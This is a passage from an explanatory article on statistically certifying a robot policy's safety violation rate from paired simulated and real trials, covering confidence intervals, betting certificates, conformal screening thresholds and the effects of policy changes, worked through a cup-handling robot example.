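More simulated runs would barely narrow the interval. With an unlimited number, the second term under the root would vanish, but the interval would still run from 3.9% to 10.1%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same method for robot manipulation, also notes this limit. Narrowing the interval further would take more pairs or a simulator that agrees better with reality.

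### Why the simulator must agree run by run

A simulator can get the overall violation rate right and still be no help. Throughout the following table, the pairs have 8 violations in the simulator and 14 in reality, so the estimate is always 7%. Only the number of pairs with a violation in both changes.

| Violations in common | Pairs that disagree | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 4.5% to 9.5% |
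| 6 | 10 | 3.8% to 10.2% |
| 4 | 14 | 3.3% to 10.7% |
| 0 | 22 | 2.3% to 11.7% |

With eight in common, the policy would pass. With four or fewer, the interval is wider than the one from real runs alone, because the correction adds more noise than the simulated runs remove. Badithela and colleagues explain that simulation helps only if the paired differences vary less than the real outcomes do. For the cup robot, the variance is 0.0491 for the paired differences and 0.0651 for the real outcomes.

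Badithela and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm that picked up about 120 different objects, scoring each run for partial success. For one policy, real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72, and the method saved more than 25% of the real trials. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. When they removed the hardest of the four starting positions from the second test, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had apparently captured the difference between easy and hard positions, but not which objects would cause trouble at the easy ones.

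In driving, a simulator that matches reality more closely can greatly reduce the number of real tests needed. In *Sim2Val* (2025), the simulator reconstructs recorded road scenes, and the same driving policy runs in both the recorded scenes and their reconstructions. For the closest distance to another object at intersections, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and 138 paired samples plus 781 simulated ones were as informative as 807 real samples alone. But distance changes gradually, whereas a safety verdict can differ between two nearly identical runs if they fall on opposite sides of the limit.

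The engineers can protect themselves against a poor simulator by giving it less weight. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the simulator's contribution by a number λ chosen from the data. Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the simulator. For the cup robot, the best λ is about 0.64, which lowers the upper end of the interval from 10.2% to 10.02%, still just above the limit.

Another approach is to assume a limit on the gap between simulator and reality. Vincent and colleagues use simulated runs to derive bounds that hold as long as the gap stays within that limit. The 2,000 simulated runs put the simulated rate below 4.9%, so if the engineers assumed a gap of at most 5 percentage points, the real rate would be below 9.9% and the policy would pass. But their own pairs allow a gap of up to 6.1 points, so they have no basis for that assumption.

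### Few violations and repeated looks

These intervals assume that the estimate follows a bell curve, which is a rough approximation with only 14 real violations. For the 200 real runs alone, an exact method gives an upper end of 11.5% instead of 10.5%. Badithela and colleagues use intervals that are valid for any number of runs. They found that the simpler intervals from a method like the one in *Sim2Val* sometimes contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level.

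After seeing 10.2%, the engineers will be tempted to run 30 more pairs and recalculate. Repeating this until the policy passes would give an unsafe policy many chances to pass by luck. To avoid this, they can decide in advance how many times to check the results and use a stricter interval for each check, or choose a method that allows them to stop at any time.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) develops a method of the latter kind. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that the real violation rate is 10%. Each safe run multiplies the money by 1.033 and each violation multiplies it by 0.7. At a true rate of 10%, the bet is fair, because 0.9 × 1.033 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 1. The chance that the money ever reaches 40 is then at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%, however often the engineers check it. At higher rates the gambler loses on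 average, so reaching 40 is evidence against those rates too. If the true rate is 7%, the money typically grows by about 0.55% per run and reaches 40 after about 670 real runs.

This method uses simulators only to help choose the size of each bet, and real runs determine the payoff. If the gambler trusted the simulator's estimate of 4%, the best bet would multiply the money by 1.067 after a safe run and by 0.4 after a violation. If the true violation rate were 7%, the money would shrink over many runs. A bad simulator can therefore delay approval, but it can't raise an unsafe policy's chance of passing above the stated 2.5%. Chen and Weng use many simulators and shift their trust towards those that best predict the real results. In their experiments, this made the intervals about half as wide as those of other methods, and about a third narrower when there were at most 30 real runs.

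### The floor on real testing

Suppose the policy had committed no violations at all. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 5%, as in the RAND calculation for autonomous cars, gives an upper limit *p* on its true rate after *n* independent runs, with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

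| Real runs without a violation | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A limit of 10% requires 29 clean runs, but a limit of 0.01% requires 30,000, and nobody will test a cup robot that many times before release. The runs also have to be independent. If a robot puts away the same cup in the same kitchen 300 times, the engineers learn little about the other 39 kinds of cup.

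Simulation doesn't remove this floor. The simulator either reproduces or misses each real violation, so the real rate is at most the simulated rate plus the rate of missed violations. A million simulated runs can show that the simulated rate is close to zero, but only real trials give evidence about missed violations. If 200 pairs contain no missed violations, their rate could still be 1.5%.

### More real runs near the limit

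The engineers can add real runs where the predicted safety margin is close to zero, because runs there are the most informative, as in Li and Xiu's hybrid method. *ROBOGATE* (2026) likewise concentrates its tests near the boundary where a robot policy fails half the time.

Suppose 10% of the simulated runs have a predicted margin within 1 cm of zero. Of the 200 real runs, 20 belong to this group and 9 of them had violations. The other 180 had 5. The engineers add 60 real runs near the limit and see 27 more violations. If they simply pooled everything, they would get 41 violations in 260 runs, or 15.8%, because they had deliberately chosen difficult layouts. They have to weight each group by its share of ordinary use:

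0.1 × 36/80 + 0.9 × 5/180 = 4.5% + 2.5% = 7%.

The bell-curve approximation now gives an interval of 4.5% to 9.5%, which would pass. But this is an unplanned second look, and it relies on 5 violations among the 180 runs where the simulator predicted a comfortable margin. With so few violations, the true rate in that group could be about 6.4%, which alone would raise the total to 10.2%. The added runs made the estimate near the limit much more precise, and most of the remaining uncertainty is now about the comfortable-margin group.

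### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

The corrected estimate covers the declared conditions as a whole. It gives little protection when someone uses the simulator for a glass jar or a dark kitchen, so the simulator also needs a rule for when to give no verdict.

The engineers could train five versions of the simulator and measure how much the versions' predictions differ for each run. They would then set a threshold for disagreement so that the simulator refuses at most 5% of held-out familiar runs. This limits unnecessary refusals but doesn't show how many unfamiliar inputs the rule catches, since all five versions may make the same mistake. The engineers therefore have to stage unfamiliar cases, such as the jar, and count how many the simulator refuses. They must follow up each refused run with a real test or count it as a violation. If the simulator refused 3% of ordinary runs and they counted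 all of those as violations, the violation rate in the remaining runs could be at most 7.2%.

### Calibrating a threshold on known hazards

Suppose the engineers also want to use the simulator to screen layouts after deployment. Before each job, the simulator calculates a risk score, and the robot asks for help if the score reaches a threshold. The engineers want the screen to miss at most a small share δ of hazards, meaning layouts where the real robot would commit a violation.

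Conformal calibration sets this threshold from hazards that the engineers kept out of training. Suppose they have 49 and set the threshold at the lowest of their 49 scores. A new hazard slips through only if its score is lower still. If nothing distinguishes the new hazard from the old ones, each of the 50 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 50, or 2%. With *n* hazards, the smallest achievable δ is 1/(*n* + 1), which means that

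*n* ≥ 1/δ − 1.

The engineers need 19 hazards for a δ of 5%, but the paired trials produced only 14, enough for a δ of 6.7%. At a violation rate of 7%, they would need about 270 real runs to collect 19. A δ of 0.1% requires 999 hazards.

The guarantee holds for any risk score, even a useless one. Mootz and colleagues point out that a worse score typically leads to more refusals of safe actions. If the scores were random numbers, a screen that misses 2% of hazards would also stop about 98% of safe jobs. So the overlap between safe and unsafe cases in the latent state affects how useful the screen is, but not whether the guarantee holds.

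The 2% is also an average over the sets of 49 hazards that the engineers might have collected. For the set they have, the chance that the screen misses more than 5% of new hazards is 0.95⁴⁹, or about 8%. A larger set with the same δ would reduce this chance.

### How a changed policy breaks the guarantee

The argument requires the old and new hazards to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. This is true if they all arise independently under the same conditions and policy. It can fail when the policy changes, even if the kitchen, the robot and the simulator stay the same.

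Suppose the screen misses 1% of hazards in slow movements and 20% of those in fast ones. Under version 12, only 5% of hazards involve fast movements, so the screen misses

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

Version 13 works faster, and 60% of its hazards involve fast movements. The same screen with the same threshold now misses

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.4%.

Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured this effect in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, using a published world model and 192 recorded steps of a real robot arm. They calibrated the model's error range to contain the true next observation 90% of the time. They imitated a policy change by sampling large movements more often from the same recordings. Under the strongest shift, the range contained the true observation only 55.0% of the time, although neither the model nor the robot's physics had changed.

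Mittal and Gupta restored the coverage to 90.9% by giving more weight to the calibration cases that the new policy makes more common. For the cup robot, each fast hazard would count 0.6/0.05 = 12 times and each slow one 0.4/0.95 = 0.42 times. But a few heavily weighted cases then determine the threshold. In their experiment, 500 weighted calibration cases gave only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. If version 12 never moved fast, there would be no fast cases to reweight. The correction also assumes that the recorded state and action contain everything that affects the outcome. The cart log did not meet this assumption because it left out the wet floor.

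### Attributing the disagreements

Ten of the 200 pairs disagree, and the engineers should find out why each one does. They begin by having one person judge both recordings in a pair by the same rules, since the disagreement may come from the judging. Wan and colleagues point out that a generated run requires two judgments, one on what the policy did and one on whether the run ends as the real one would have.

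Next, they replay the real robot's recorded actions in the simulator. If the cup falls in reality but not in the replay, the simulator mispredicted their effect. If the cup falls in the replay too, the policy must have acted differently in the original simulated run, perhaps because the generated images looked different. Yu and colleagues warn that many world models predict well from real histories but much worse when a policy acts on their own predictions, so a successful replay doesn't rule out a simulator error. Finally, the engineers repeat the real run several times from the same layout. If the cup falls only sometimes, chance may explain the disagreement.

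Suppose that in five of the eight missed violations, a cup slipped out of the gripper. If the simulator makes objects stick to the gripper on contact, as the one used by Nishizawa and colleagues does, it can never show a slip, so it could not have predicted these five failures of the policy. Suppose also that in the two violations that appeared only in the simulator, the arm hit a shelf that it cleared in reality. If the real arm clears the shelf in every repeat, these are false alarms caused by the simulator.

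Real failures are scarce, as Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge. Eight cases are too few for firm conclusions about rates, but they are enough to identify a missing mechanism such as slipping. If the engineers use these cases to repair the simulator, they can no longer use the same pairs to measure how well it agrees with reality.

### The decision

The upper end of the declared interval is 10.2%, so the policy doesn't pass. The engineers don't have enough evidence to deploy it, but they haven't shown it to be unsafe either, since the best estimate is 7%.

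Switching to a one-sided 95% bound after seeing the result would double the allowed chance of passing an unsafe policy, from the declared 2.5% to 5%. That bound puts the whole 5% error on the dangerous side and comes to 9.7%, so the policy would pass. Rules fixed in advance can also be too simple. *ROBOGATE* requires a policy to meet five thresholds at once, including no collisions and drops in at most 3% of runs. It applies these thresholds to observed results, so a policy with a true collision rate of 13% could still complete 20 runs without a collision.

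If the true violation rate is 7%, the engineers would need about 515 new pairs for an 80% chance of passing, or about 570 real runs without the simulator. They could instead fix the gripper, because five of the 14 violations were slips. Without those five, the policy would have had 9 violations in 200 runs. However, the robot with the fixed gripper would be a new system and would need its own test.

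### What voids the result

The declaration should list the changes after which the result no longer counts.

| Change | What the engineers must redo |
|---|---|
| New policy weights, gripper, camera position or control rate | The real trials and the screening threshold |
| New kinds of cup or a new kitchen | Real trials in the new conditions |
| A different mix of the same conditions | The weighting, plus real trials for conditions with few runs |
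| New simulator version | The simulated half of each pair, before the next use |
| New judge or new rules for judging | The scoring of all recordings |

Small hardware changes belong on the list because a policy may depend on details nobody intended it to learn. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a policy can adapt to a constant camera misalignment during training and then fail when the misalignment changes. New objects can matter just as much. In one of the survey's examples, a suction gripper succeeded on 98% of basic objects but only 58% of objects chosen to be difficult.

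A new simulator version doesn't invalidate a decision based on real trials. The engineers can rerun the 200 recorded layouts in the new version to get new pairs without running the robot again, as long as nobody trained that version on those runs.

After a policy update, old results can still reduce the number of real runs needed. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict real outcomes from simulations, earlier policy versions and related robots, without requiring matched pairs. They then correct its predictions with real runs of the current policy, which they keep separate from the training data. This reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%, so in the best case about 123 real runs would give the same precision as 200 without the method. The runs used for the correction must come from the new policy under the conditions it will meet in use.
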